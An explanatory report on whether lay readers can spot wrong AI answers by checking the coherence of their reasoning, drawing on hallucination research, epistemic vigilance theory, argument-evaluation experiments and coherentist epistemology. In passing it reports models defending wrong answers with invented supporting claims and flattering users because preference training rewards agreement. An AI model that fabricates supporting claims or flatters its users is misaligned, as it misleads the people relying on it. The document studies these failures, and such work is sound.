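# Can People Catch Fluent but Wrong AI Answers by Checking the Reasoning?

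## What it means to check an answer's reasoning

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually give reasons for their answers, such as a few figures, a derivation or a paragraph of explanation. Lay readers, meaning people without expertise in the answer's subject, often have little else to go on, so they judge whether the reasoning is coherent. This check catches only some wrong answers.

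Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, recorded an example of each, both from ChatGPT running the 2024 model GPT-4o. In one, ChatGPT answered yes to the question of whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, citing populations of over 213 million for Brazil and around 430 million for the whole continent. Those figures put Brazil's share at just under 50%. A reader can find this mistake by comparing the two numbers, without knowing any geography.

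The other example was a puzzle. Someone places one grain of rice on the first square of a Go board, two on the second, and keeps doubling from square to square. How many grains go on the last? ChatGPT used the wrong board size. Suppose it used the 64 squares of a chessboard. Doubling one grain 63 times puts 2⁶³ grains, about 9.2 quintillion, on the last square. A full-size Go board has 361 points where its 19 horizontal and 19 vertical lines cross. If those points count as the squares, the last one gets 2³⁶⁰ grains, a number with 109 digits. The two derivations use the same steps and differ only in the board size. The participant who got ChatGPT's answer at first judged it correct, and found the error only after checking sources.

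### Four kinds of check

A reader with an answer in front of her can do four different things to test it, and they don't catch the same mistakes.

| Check | What the reader compares the answer with | Brazil answer | Go-board answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | Its own other sentences | Fails: 213 is about half of 430 | Passes |
| Memory | What she already believes | Fails if she has a rough idea of Brazil's share | Fails if she knows the size of a Go board |
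| Look-up | A source outside the answer | Fails | Fails |
| Solving again | Her own solution | Fails | Fails only if she gets the board size from somewhere else |

Checking the fit and comparing with memory both count as checking the reasoning, because the reader needs only the text and her own memory and judgment. This report calls both of them "coherence checks". They judge an answer by whether its steps fit one another, the conclusion and what the reader already believes. Looking up the two populations or working the problem out from scratch is different, because the reader could do either without reading ChatGPT's reasons and still learn whether the answer is right. Some cases are less clear. Dividing 213 by 430 is a calculation, but it counts as checking the fit because both numbers come from the answer. Similarly, a reader who redoes the rice puzzle using the board size given in the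 answer confirms only the doubling.

Memory is, almost by definition, the weak part of the coherence check for a lay reader, and it can also mislead. For the experiment that included the Brazil question, Kim and colleagues kept only two-choice questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, which is worse than chance. On such questions, a correct answer may well seem wrong to the reader.

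In daily use, people tend to run the checks in sequence, starting with the easiest. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) said they verified answers only if they seemed "wrong or unclear", and another said they were more likely to verify an answer the more "illogical" it seemed. People who work this way run further checks only when an answer fails the coherence check, so they would not have looked up the Go-board answer.

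Readers also usually have to look things up themselves. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) examined 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. Of the qualifying answers, 31.9% contained language attributing a claim to some source, and 1.33% contained an explicit web link. Still, when Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users in *When Should I Trust This?*, the steps people reported most often were all forms of look-up: searching online, reviewing the chatbot's sources, and seeing what others had written on the topic. The ranking leaves out the coherence check because the seven steps offered in the survey did not include rereading the reasoning or redoing the problem.

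### Why a wrong answer reads like a right one

The language models behind these assistants write an answer one word or word fragment at a time, basing each choice on the question and everything written so far. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that this text carries no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model learns from examples of fluent language to produce more of it. With enough text, errors in spelling and matching brackets disappear because both follow regular patterns, but a particular person's birthday follows no pattern. A sentence that gives the wrong date can still be grammatical. When OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who is one of them, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

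Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most tests give credit for a correct answer and none for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. Because o4-mini answered 24% correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%, a ranking based only on correct answers would place o4-mini slightly higher despite its many more errors.

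Missing knowledge explains only some wrong answers. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, which would leave the car at home, because most of the text they learned from associates short distances with walking. On 500 everyday questions designed to contain a similar trap, with web search switched off, the error rate was 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. The error in the rice puzzle may have a similar cause. The traditional version uses a chessboard, so the model may have defaulted to the familiar 64 squares, but this is a guess.

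A model produces its reasons by the same word-by-word process as its answer. Kim and colleagues think that models give reasons unasked because people prefer longer, more detailed responses and developers train models on those preferences. Once a model has opened with "Yes", every later word depends on it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) built sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often stated a wrong answer and then defended it with at least one false claim. When the researchers tested the models on their own mistakes separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of them and GPT-4 identified 87%. So a false supporting claim doesn't show that the model lacked the correct information, because it may have written the claim to match its opening word.

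### Three kinds of shown reasoning

"The reasoning" can mean three different texts, and a reader often can't tell from the screen which of them she has.

A reasoning trace is the text a model produces before its final answer. OpenAI's documentation describes models that use internal reasoning tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) to plan, compare alternatives and handle ambiguity before they respond. A trace can be long and messy, with false starts left in.

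A reasoning summary is a shortened version of the trace. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries and hide the traces. According to Anthropic's documentation, the visible text is "never the raw chain of thought", and a setting controls whether even the summary appears. A reader checking for coherence therefore cannot find a contradiction in the trace if the summary leaves it out.

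An after-the-fact explanation is a justification written once the answer is fixed. It gives grounds for thinking the answer correct, which is a different thing from an account of how the model got there. Palod and colleagues needed all three texts for an experiment, and the way they made them shows the difference well. DeepSeek R1, a model whose trace is open to view, answered a set of hard exam problems. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, condensed R1's traces into summaries. A third, DeepSeek V3, wrote arguments for R1's answers. V3 had not produced those answers, so its arguments could not have been a record of how R1 reached them, however sensible they sounded. (Whether a trace itself reports what led a model to its answer is a further question.)

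The Brazil answer is an after-the-fact explanation, because Kim and colleagues gave ChatGPT the wrong answer and asked why it was correct. The model added population figures to a "yes" that the researchers had supplied, which partly explains why the two clash. But the team found that responses obtained this way resembled the ones ChatGPT gave when simply asked the question.

### Measuring whether readers can tell right from wrong

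Suppose a researcher shows people a mix of correct and wrong answers and asks them to flag the wrong ones. Two numbers describe each person's performance: the hit rate, which is the share of wrong answers they flag, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct answers they flag. Studies of overreliance, which means accepting a wrong AI answer, often report only the equivalent of the hit rate, which can be badly misleading.

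Two hypothetical readers, Vera and Sam, each judge 100 answers, 50 of which are wrong. Both flag 40 of the wrong answers, a hit rate of 80%. Vera also flags 5 of the 50 correct answers, while Sam, who is suspicious of everything a chatbot produces, flags 40 of them. The answers Vera flags are wrong 89% of the time, but the ones Sam flags are wrong only half the time, which is no better than if he had picked 80 answers at random. Palod and colleagues make the same point with a more extreme case, in which a user who calls every answer wrong gets the best score on a measure that counts only misplaced trust.

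What separates Vera from Sam is discrimination, how well a reader tells right from wrong, as distinct from how readily she accepts answers in general. The standard measure comes from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how well an observer separates two kinds of thing. Psychologists first used it to study perception, for instance whether a listener can tell a tone from silence. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formula:

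d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The calculation assumes that every answer strikes a reader as more or less suspicious, and that she flags those above a certain threshold. Wrong answers seem more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, and each forms a bell curve. The function z converts a share into a distance along such a curve, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. A share of 50% becomes 0, because half of a bell curve lies on either side of its middle; 84% becomes roughly 1, and 16% roughly −1. Applied to the hit rate, z gives the distance from the threshold up to the middle of the curve for wrong answers. Applied to the false-alarm rate, it gives the same distance for correct answers, with a minus sign if the middle of their curve lies below the threshold. Subtracting the second distance from the first gives the distance between the middles of the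 two curves, which doesn't depend on where the threshold is.

For Vera, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so her d′ is 2.12. For Sam, both z-values are 0.84, so his d′ is 0, the value for a reader who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones.

A person's hit rate can change a lot while their discrimination stays the same. In Stanislaw and Todorov's worked example, a hit rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 31% give a d′ of 2. If that person requires stronger evidence before saying yes, so that the hit rate falls to 50%, the false-alarm rate drops to about 2% and d′ is still 2. A warning label that makes people flag more answers could therefore raise the hit rate without making them better at telling wrong answers from right ones.

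The measure is independent of the reader's general suspicion only if both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, and a simple test with two responses can't show whether they are. It also fails at extreme rates, because a hit rate of 100% corresponds to an infinite z. Participants can easily reach 100% in small experiments such as those by Kim and colleagues and Palod and colleagues, which each gave every participant only four wrong answers to judge. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the totals of wrong and correct answers.

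Both experiments also used answers that were wrong half the time. Palod and colleagues did so deliberately, reasoning that with a nearly perfect model, people who trust every answer are right most of the time and every kind of explanation looks good. Outside the laboratory, wrong answers may be much rarer. If Vera checks 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong, at her usual rates she flags 40 wrong answers and 95 correct ones. Her d′ is still 2.12, but 70% of the answers she flags are now correct.

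## How people vet what they are told

People learn most of what they know from others, some of whom are mistaken or lying. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) claim that humans have a set of mental processes, which they call epistemic vigilance, for judging whether to believe what others tell them. On their account, one of these processes is a coherence check, so the theory gives some reason to expect the check to work on an AI's answer too.

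Their argument starts from a conflict of interest between listeners, who want true and relevant information, and speakers, who want to produce some effect in listeners and do best by choosing whatever message produces it, true or not. If listeners believed everything, speakers could exploit them until listening was no longer worthwhile. Because people still communicate constantly, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners adjust their trust well enough for both sides to gain on average. Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust. For example, people walking through a crowd trust strangers not to run into them but still loosely monitor where everyone is going.

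This is mainly an argument about deception. Sperber and colleagues think honest mistakes are a smaller problem, because other people are wrong no more often than listeners are, and listeners should benefit even from trusting others' competence blindly. A chatbot's wrong answer is usually closer to an honest mistake than to a lie, so the need to guard against liars is only indirect evidence that people will be good at catching it.

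### Judging the source and judging the content

A listener can assess whether the speaker is believable or whether the claim is. A believable speaker must be competent and well-meaning, and children as young as three prefer informants who have been accurate before and who seem kind. People often rely on general impressions of a speaker because it takes effort to adjust their trust to the topic and the occasion, as they ideally would. Sperber and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated how trustworthy faces looked. Ratings made after a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit.

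People can accept a logical proof or reject a contradiction no matter who says it. They have to test other claims against what they already believe, but they don't have time to check each one against everything they know. Sperber and colleagues propose that listeners test a claim only against the few related beliefs that come to mind as they understand it. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. You also know that medical training takes many years, so you must give up either your belief about Gil's job or some of your confidence in Lucy.

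What happens in such a conflict depends on how much the listener trusts each side:

- If the source seems unreliable, the listener rejects the claim. A drunk in the street who reports a white elephant around the corner changes nobody's mind.
- If the source has authority and the listener's own belief is weak, the belief gives way. You took Gil for someone in his early twenties, he says he is 29, and you correct yourself.
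- If the listener is confident of both, she has to revise one of them, and usually has to think consciously about which.

A lay reader who asks an AI about an unfamiliar subject is often like the person guessing Gil's age. She has only a vague belief and regards the assistant as well informed, so when they disagree she changes her mind. That is sensible if the answer is right, but she may also accept a wrong answer after noticing that it conflicts with what she believed. She may also miss the conflict, because she checks the answer only against the beliefs that come to mind. Someone who knows that a Go board is bigger than a chessboard might not think of it while following a long series of doublings.

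The theory also explains why speakers give reasons. A speaker who expects doubt can remind the listener of things they already accept, or add things they will take on trust, until they can't coherently accept all of these and still reject the conclusion. So reasons are partly a tool for overcoming a listener's vigilance, and a listener who relies on coherence gives the speaker a way to do this.

### How well people judge other people's arguments

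Mercier, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote the vigilance paper, argues that people are biased and undemanding when they produce arguments but much better at evaluating those of others, so more debate improves outcomes. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), he and Sperber say that when small groups solve problems, whoever has the best solution is much more likely to convince the others.

The evidence comes largely from puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat costs $1 more than a ball, and the two together cost $1.10. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people say 10, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20. In another puzzle, Paul is looking at Linda, who is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking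 at her. Most people say there is no way to tell.

Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, had people solve such puzzles and then read one argument by an earlier participant. The results for people who read an argument against their own answer were lopsided:

| Puzzle and participants | Started wrong, read an argument for the right answer | Started right, read an argument for the wrong answer |
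|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball and two similar problems, 42 students in Paris | 18 of 40 switched | 0 of 35 switched |
| Marriage puzzle, online | 65 of 166 switched | 0 of 19 switched |
| Marriage puzzle, online, with arguments picked at random | 41 of 83 switched | 0 of 20 switched |

(The row for the Paris students counts occasions because each student solved three problems.) The arguments were written by strangers of no particular standing, with no tone of voice or phrases such as "it's obvious". Of the 65 people who switched in the larger online experiment, 62 could then explain the right answer properly. People who started with a wrong answer were more likely to switch if they thought more highly of their own reasons (46%) than if they thought less of them (30%).

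Trouche and colleagues also tested whether the wording of the arguments was what persuaded people. They changed the question to whether a married person was looking at another married person, which can't be determined, and showed people the same arguments as before. Only 1 of the 26 who had answered correctly changed her mind.

Discussion helped more than a single written argument. Of 87 Swiss students, 22% solved the marriage puzzle alone, and 63% had the right answer after talking it over in groups of three to five. All 11 groups in which someone had already solved it ended up right, including five in which one person faced others who all agreed on the wrong answer. Of the 11 groups with no such member, three worked it out and eight stayed wrong. (The researchers left out another group, which had a member with the right answer and still settled on "cannot be determined". It argued that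 widowers and people in civil unions fit neither category.)

Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, repeated this with 226 students in 12 university classes. In six classes students could talk to their neighbours, and in the other six they could only show each other their answers. Talking spread the right answer through whole classes, once from 2 students out of 14 and once from 3 out of 24. Seeing other people's answers without discussion didn't speed up improvement. In one talking group, nobody had the right answer at the start or end of the discussion.

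The same team then used the marriage puzzle online to separate the effect of an argument from the effect of its source. People who had first answered wrong were told that 45 of 50 earlier participants had answered "yes", which is correct, and none changed their minds. When they also saw an argument for each side, 62% did. In another version, the experimenters announced the correct answer, which persuaded 39% without an argument and 78% with one. Of the 22 people who accepted the answer on authority alone, only 7 could give a complete argument for it.

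So people can recognise a good argument without help from the source. There is less evidence that they can recognise a bad one, which is what catching wrong AI answers requires. Nearly everyone who resisted arguments for the wrong answer had solved the puzzle themselves, so they could compare the arguments with their own solution as well as check them for coherence.

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) got people to judge their own arguments without knowing it. The 237 online participants solved five logic problems and wrote a reason for each answer. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and argument supposedly from someone else. For one problem, the argument was really their own, and the screen showed a different answer as their original one. Of the 108 people in the analysis who hadn't noticed the swap, 56% rejected their own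 argument. In a second experiment, 58% of 86 such people did.

People rejected their own arguments more often when the answers were invalid. In the first experiment they rejected 66% of their arguments for invalid answers and 41% of those for valid ones, and in the second, 69% and 43%. Treating these as hit and false-alarm rates gives a d′ of about 0.63 for the first experiment and 0.68 for the second. Each person judged only one such argument, so these figures describe the group. They are better than guessing but far below the 2.12 of the hypothetical reader Vera. People were still better at telling valid answers from invalid ones here than when they were writing the arguments. In the second experiment they first answered quickly and then had to justify their answers. On the problem that the researchers later used for the swap, they changed 13% of the valid answers and 17% of the invalid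 ones while justifying them, a difference that chance could easily explain.

About half the participants said afterwards that they had noticed the trick, and the analysis excludes them. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that those who noticed tended to be the better logicians, and that the others may not have been paying much attention. Inattention is a fair worry about the 56%, but it doesn't easily explain why people rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. Leaving out the better logicians may well have made the group look less discerning than people in general.

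### Why the results may not carry over to AI answers

The people in these experiments had already committed to an answer, or thought they had, and the argument contradicted it. This probably matters a lot. Trouche and colleagues note that people who agree with an argument's conclusion evaluate the argument only superficially and are worse at telling whether it is valid. A person who asks a chatbot something usually has no answer of their own to defend. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* likewise says that group discussion seems to help when people share incentives but disagree about something, and a person reading a single answer alone has no one to disagree with.

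Trust may weaken scrutiny further. Mercier and Sperber (2019) predict that a speaker's standing affects how much effort people put into understanding the speaker's reasons, but not the verdict they reach for a given amount of effort. A sound proof should convince a competent audience equally well whoever presents it. In a test they report, people rated equally strong arguments from highly trusted and highly distrusted sources, and the source didn't seem to affect the ratings. If they are right, someone who trusts an assistant can still recognize a flaw in its reasons, but is less likely to read them closely enough to find it.

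Anyone could also verify the answers to the puzzles with simple arithmetic or logic. Discussion can make things worse when people lack the relevant concepts. Trouche, Sander and Mercier discuss an older study in which 13-year-olds gave more wrong answers to a physics problem after discussing it. The problem depended on the difference between ordinary and angular speed, which the children had presumably never encountered. Trouche and colleagues suggest that those with the wrong answer may have had quite sensible arguments, as many defenders of wrong physical theories have had. A lay reader with a question about tax law or drug interactions is in much the same position.

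People don't always accept the right answer, even to a problem they are able to solve. In the 2014 experiments, groups of French ten-year-olds discussed three arithmetic problems. On two of them, 14 of the 15 groups that included a child with the right answer adopted it. On the third, about a stamp collector's trades, only 8 of 13 such groups did, and confident children often persuaded their group to accept a wrong answer.

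### Whether people believe first and check later

Some psychologists doubt that people are as vigilant as Sperber and colleagues think. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, defended the philosopher Spinoza's idea that people accept a statement in the act of understanding it and reject it, if at all, only afterwards. In a typical experiment, people learned supposed Hopi vocabulary from sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE. Distracting them while that word appeared made them more likely to remember false sentences as true. *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), by Gilbert's group, used more realistic material. People read false information about a criminal defendant and then decided on the defendant's punishment, and those who were distracted tended to believe what they had read. If Gilbert is right, a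 busy reader will go on believing an AI's false claim unless she finds the time to reject it.

Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody had any reason to care what a Monishna is, and that nothing useful follows from learning that it isn't a star. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov used statements that would be informative if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", people no longer accepted them automatically.

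Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2009) found that people quickly reject false statements, even while busy with a second task, if they already have relevant beliefs. Readers seem to do this without trying. In one experiment, people were slower to respond "yes" just after reading a sentence they knew to be false, even though the task had nothing to do with truth. But this quick rejection occurred only on subjects the readers knew something about, which excludes most of the questions a lay reader needs an AI's help with.

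According to the communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people presume that others are honest and often don't even consider deceit until something triggers suspicion. Triggers include an apparent motive to lie, a shifty manner, an internally inconsistent message, a conflict with known facts and a warning from somebody else. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian accepts that communication is mostly reliable but attributes this to honest speakers rather than vigilant listeners, partly because people are so bad at detecting lies. Sperber and colleagues agree that detecting lies is hard, even for trained people, but maintain that speakers are honest partly because listeners are vigilant. The disagreement is hard to settle by watching ordinary conversation, since both sides would expect to see honest speech.

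The disagreement between these accounts matters less for AI answers than it might seem, because Sperber and colleagues, Levine, and Gilbert all expect readers to accept a false statement if they have nothing to set against it. Sperber and colleagues hold that understanding leads to acceptance unless vigilance turns up a reason to doubt. Levine similarly holds that people believe what they are told unless something triggers suspicion, and Gilbert thinks acceptance comes even sooner. In Michaelian's view, people get by mainly because speakers are honest. If so, years of successful conversation may have taught them little about spotting errors, and a chatbot's accuracy is its users' main protection.

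### Maynard's hypothesis about AI text

A chatbot's answer sets off few of Levine's triggers, since it shows no motive or manner and is usually coherent. Maynard (2026) makes a similar observation in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* and hypothesizes that AI assistants may bypass vigilance without deceiving anyone, because they have traits that are informative in a person but not in a machine. A person who speaks fluently about a hard subject has usually thought about it, and a person who patiently helps a stranger has given up time to do so. Language models easily produce fluent and helpful text, whether or not it is correct. Maynard calls such traits "honest non-signals" because a model's fluency, for example, is real but isn't evidence of knowledge.

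He distinguishes them from the cheap talk that people have learned to ignore. Everybody knows that advertisers want a sale and can call any product the best. An AI answer looks as though it took effort, responds to the user's exact question and has no obvious motive behind it.

Maynard proposes four ways this could weaken vigilance. First, fluent text feels true. Second, an assistant that is warm and appears expert seems like a trustworthy specialist, although it has nothing at stake. Third, users who ask a chatbot whether an argument is good leave the evaluation to it. Fourth, training on human preferences makes models agree with their users, without the signs that reveal a human flatterer.

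Maynard says that nobody had yet tested the hypothesis directly. The indirect evidence is strongest on the effects of fluency and flattery. Psychologists have repeatedly found that statements seem truer when they are easy to read, sometimes even to people who know they are false. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on human feedback tend to agree with their users, and that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering response to a correct one. The evidence that people hand over their judgment to AI is much weaker. Gerlich (2025) found that, among 666 people, heavier AI users scored lower on critical thinking, but people who dislike thinking critically may use AI more. Maynard also cites an experiment on AI persuasion with nearly 77,000 participants, but concedes that a short-term change of attitude is not the same as a failure of vigilance. None of this work compares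 how people vet the same text from a chatbot and from a person, which is roughly what a direct test would need. Maynard also suggests that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable because they use AI more and trust their own ability to catch its mistakes, but he acknowledges that this is speculation.

The experiments on arguments count somewhat against the broadest version of the hypothesis. Participants read text from strangers, knew almost nothing about the source, and still did better with good arguments than with bad ones. So people can still judge content when they lack useful cues about its source. Consistent with this, Maynard expects weaker effects when users know the subject well, compare several sources, face an important decision, have been warned, or keep seeing the AI's mistakes. He also thinks people may learn to discount fluent AI text, much as they learned to discount advertising.

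### The case for checking an AI's reasons

If an assistant's manner tells a reader little about whether it is right, she has to rely on the content. The argument that she can do so has four premises:

1. Readers will look at the reasons.
2. Flaws in the reasons will be visible to them.
3. Wrong answers come with worse reasons than right ones.
4. Reasons that pass inspection therefore make the answer likelier to be right.

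Mercier and his colleagues designed their experiments in a way that largely ensured premises 1 to 3 held. They showed people an argument and asked for a final answer, so people looked at the argument. The puzzles needed only arithmetic or logic that the participants already knew, so they could see the flaws. And no sound argument can support a wrong answer to such a puzzle. Trouche, Sander and Mercier make a similar point when they predict that, on this kind of problem, the person who is right can typically produce the stronger arguments.

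With a chatbot, any of the three premises can fail on its own. Some users read closely only when an answer already seems wrong. Any reader could have seen the flaw in the Brazil answer, but for the Go-board answer, premise 2 fails for most people. Premise 3 is also doubtful there, because the answer's reasoning was no worse constructed than that of correct answers.

How useful premise 4 is depends on how well the other premises hold. If readers judged 100 answers, half of them wrong, and rejected arguments at the rates in the first laziness experiment, they would accept about 30 right answers and 17 wrong ones. An answer they accepted would have a 63% chance of being right, up from 50%. Vera would accept 45 right answers and 10 wrong ones, raising that chance to 82%. If the readers from the laziness experiment inspected only half of the answers and accepted the rest unread, an answer they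 accepted would have a 54% chance of being right.

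## What a coherent explanation is evidence of

If a reader examines the reasons given for an answer and finds that they fit together, how much more should she trust the answer? Philosophers have debated a closely related question since at least the 1940s as part of their work on what justifies people's beliefs. Coherentists hold that beliefs justify one another by fitting together and need no foundation of self-evident truths.

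The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes two old objections to coherentism. A set of beliefs can fit together perfectly without any input from the world, and for every coherent set there could be an equally coherent one that contradicts it. A well-written novel is coherent, "perhaps far more so than reality itself" (Olsson, *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, 2002). Most coherentists therefore give special weight to observations, memories or reports, and ask how much further support their agreement provides.

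### What agreeing witnesses prove

In 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis defined a set of claims as coherent if each becomes more probable once you assume the rest. For example, the claims that John was at the scene of a robbery, owns the right type of gun and deposited a large sum the next day are coherent in this sense. But Olsson points out that a story can meet this definition even when its parts fit together badly. Suppose all students like parties and nobody else does, and all people in their eighties watch birds and nobody else does. Someone describes a murder suspect as a student who likes parties, is in his eighties and watches birds. Each claim follows from one of the others, so the description meets Lewis's definition, yet very few students are in their eighties. A reader who only checks that each step of an answer has support somewhere in the text could miss a clash like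 this.

In Lewis's best-known example, several relatively unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story. Each witness alone is weak evidence, but the story is probably true, because there are so many possible false stories that they would be unlikely to all tell the same one. Suppose, for illustration, that one of 100 equally likely suspects committed a robbery, and that each of two witnesses independently names the right person 30% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 99 at random. If one witness names John, the chance that John did it is 30%. If both name him, it is 95%.

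The effect is smaller for claims that can only be true or false. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, give a formula that covers any number n of equally reliable, independent sources who all report the same thing:

chance that it is true = a / (a + (1 − a)xⁿ)

Here a is the probability before anyone reports, and x measures unreliability as the chance that a source affirms the claim if it is false, divided by the chance that she affirms it if it is true. For witnesses who are right 80% of the time, x is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. One such witness raises an even chance to 80%, two raise it to 94% and three to 98%.

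All of this assumes that the reports are independent, meaning that each depends only on the fact it is about and not on what the other witnesses say. If the second witness copies the first, he will agree whether the first is right or wrong, so the probability stays at 80%. In the robbery with 100 suspects, copying would leave the probability at 30% instead of 95%. If the second witness copies half the time and otherwise judges for himself, two agreeing reports raise the probability from 50% to 86%.

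Laurence BonJour, who defended coherentism in a 1985 book, drew a stronger conclusion from the same example. He thought that enough agreement among independent witnesses would show that they were telling the truth even if none of them had any credibility to begin with, whereas Lewis thought they needed at least a little. On the usual definitions, Lewis was right. A witness with no credibility of her own is as likely to affirm a claim if it is false as if it is true, so x in the formula is 1. Then xⁿ is also 1 however many witnesses agree, and their agreement doesn't change the probability of the claim.

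Michael Huemer published the first proof along these lines but later changed his mind. He proposed other definitions of independence and of a worthless report, under which agreement could create credibility. Olsson, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, considers these definitions less natural, but he isn't neutral, since he proved the more general version of the result.

### Adding a claim that makes everything fit

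In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that making a set of beliefs more coherent can make it less likely to be true. *On Behalf of the Coherentist* (Merricks, 1995) quotes their example. A detective has good evidence that Mr. Dunnit committed a murder, including a motive and several eyewitnesses, but a credible witness reports seeing him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom this witness mistook for him. Her beliefs now fit together much better. But they are less likely to all be true, because the new set contains everything in the old one plus a further claim that might be false.

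Merricks replies that people want true beliefs, and that avoiding all error is a different goal, which someone could pursue by believing almost nothing. The particular belief that Dunnit did it becomes more probable once the twin explains the alibi. Luc Bovens and Olsson also object that Klein and Warfield compared how probable the two sets are in the abstract, while the detective also knows that somebody reported each of these things. Once you take the reports into account, the larger and more coherent set can be the more probable one.

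Both replies seem right, but they rely on the detective having evidence for the twin. A language model can invent a detail like the twin whenever its conclusion would otherwise conflict with a known fact. Suppose a model writes that a medicine is safe with alcohol, and that the leaflet's warning against the combination refers to an older formulation. The explanation removes the conflict, but if its only support is that the model wrote it, the reader has little more reason to believe the conclusion than before. When a conclusion depends on every step, each extra step also adds another chance of error. Ten independent claims that are each 95% likely to be true have only about a 60% chance of all being true.

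### Why more coherence doesn't guarantee more truth

Bovens and Hartmann (2003) and Olsson (2005) each proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of reports is more likely to be true, even when both sets come from equally reliable, independent sources.

Bovens and Hartmann's proof uses pairs of sets of claims whose order depends on how reliable the sources are. The two invented sets below contain three claims each, and the last two rows come from an extended version of the formula above.

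| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance beforehand that all three claims are true | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that exactly one is false | 20% | 0% |
| Chance that exactly two are false | 0% | 90% |
| Chance that all three are false | 70% | 0% |
| Chance that all are true, after good sources report them (x = 0.1) | 83% | 92% |
| Chance that all are true, after weak sources report them (x = 0.5) | 35% | 31% |

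Set B does better when the sources are good, because good sources might make one mistake but are unlikely to make two, and only set A can contain exactly one false claim. Weak sources could easily make two mistakes, so with them set B does worse. A measure of coherence considers only how the claims relate to one another, so it must rank the two sets the same way in both cases, and it will be wrong in one of them.

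Olsson's proof concerns two witnesses of uncertain reliability who say exactly the same thing. For any measure that rates such agreement as more coherent in some circumstances than in others, Olsson shows how to construct a case in which the more coherent testimony is less likely to be true.

These theorems rule out a guarantee, but coherence could still be a useful sign most of the time. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, sets that scored higher on almost any established measure of coherence were usually more probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that incoherence is often a good reason to reconsider one's beliefs, however strong or weak coherence is as evidence.

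### Many steps, one witness

Each step of an AI answer depends on the ones before it, so a later step tends to agree with an earlier one whether or not either is true. ChatGPT, for example, defended its wrong answers with false claims. Ten steps that fit together are therefore much weaker evidence than ten independent reports that agree.

A coherence check can catch a wrong answer only when the copying is imperfect, as in the Brazil answer, where the population figures didn't fit the "yes". If every step followed from the one before, wrong answers would never contradict themselves.

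Asking the same question again doesn't necessarily give independent evidence either, because the answers come from the same model and may share its tendency to go wrong on that question. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash 200 times whether the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, is south of the Ajay River in India. It is, but the model said no 126 times. At that rate, someone who asked three times and went with the majority would be wrong 69% of the time, compared with 63% for someone who asked once.

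### What passing and failing the check are worth

Suppose a model gets 70% of a set of questions right. Of its right answers, 98% come with coherent reasons, and so do 75% of its wrong ones. These rates are only illustrative, since the real ones depend on the model and the questions. Out of 1,000 answers, they give:

| | Coherent | Incoherent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 686 | 14 | 700 |
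| Wrong | 225 | 75 | 300 |
| Total | 911 | 89 | 1,000 |

A reader who spots every incoherence passes 911 of the 1,000 answers, and 686 of these (75%) are right. Of the 89 she fails, 14 (16%) are right. Since 70% of all the answers are right, passing raises the chance that an answer is right by 5 percentage points, while failing lowers it by 54.

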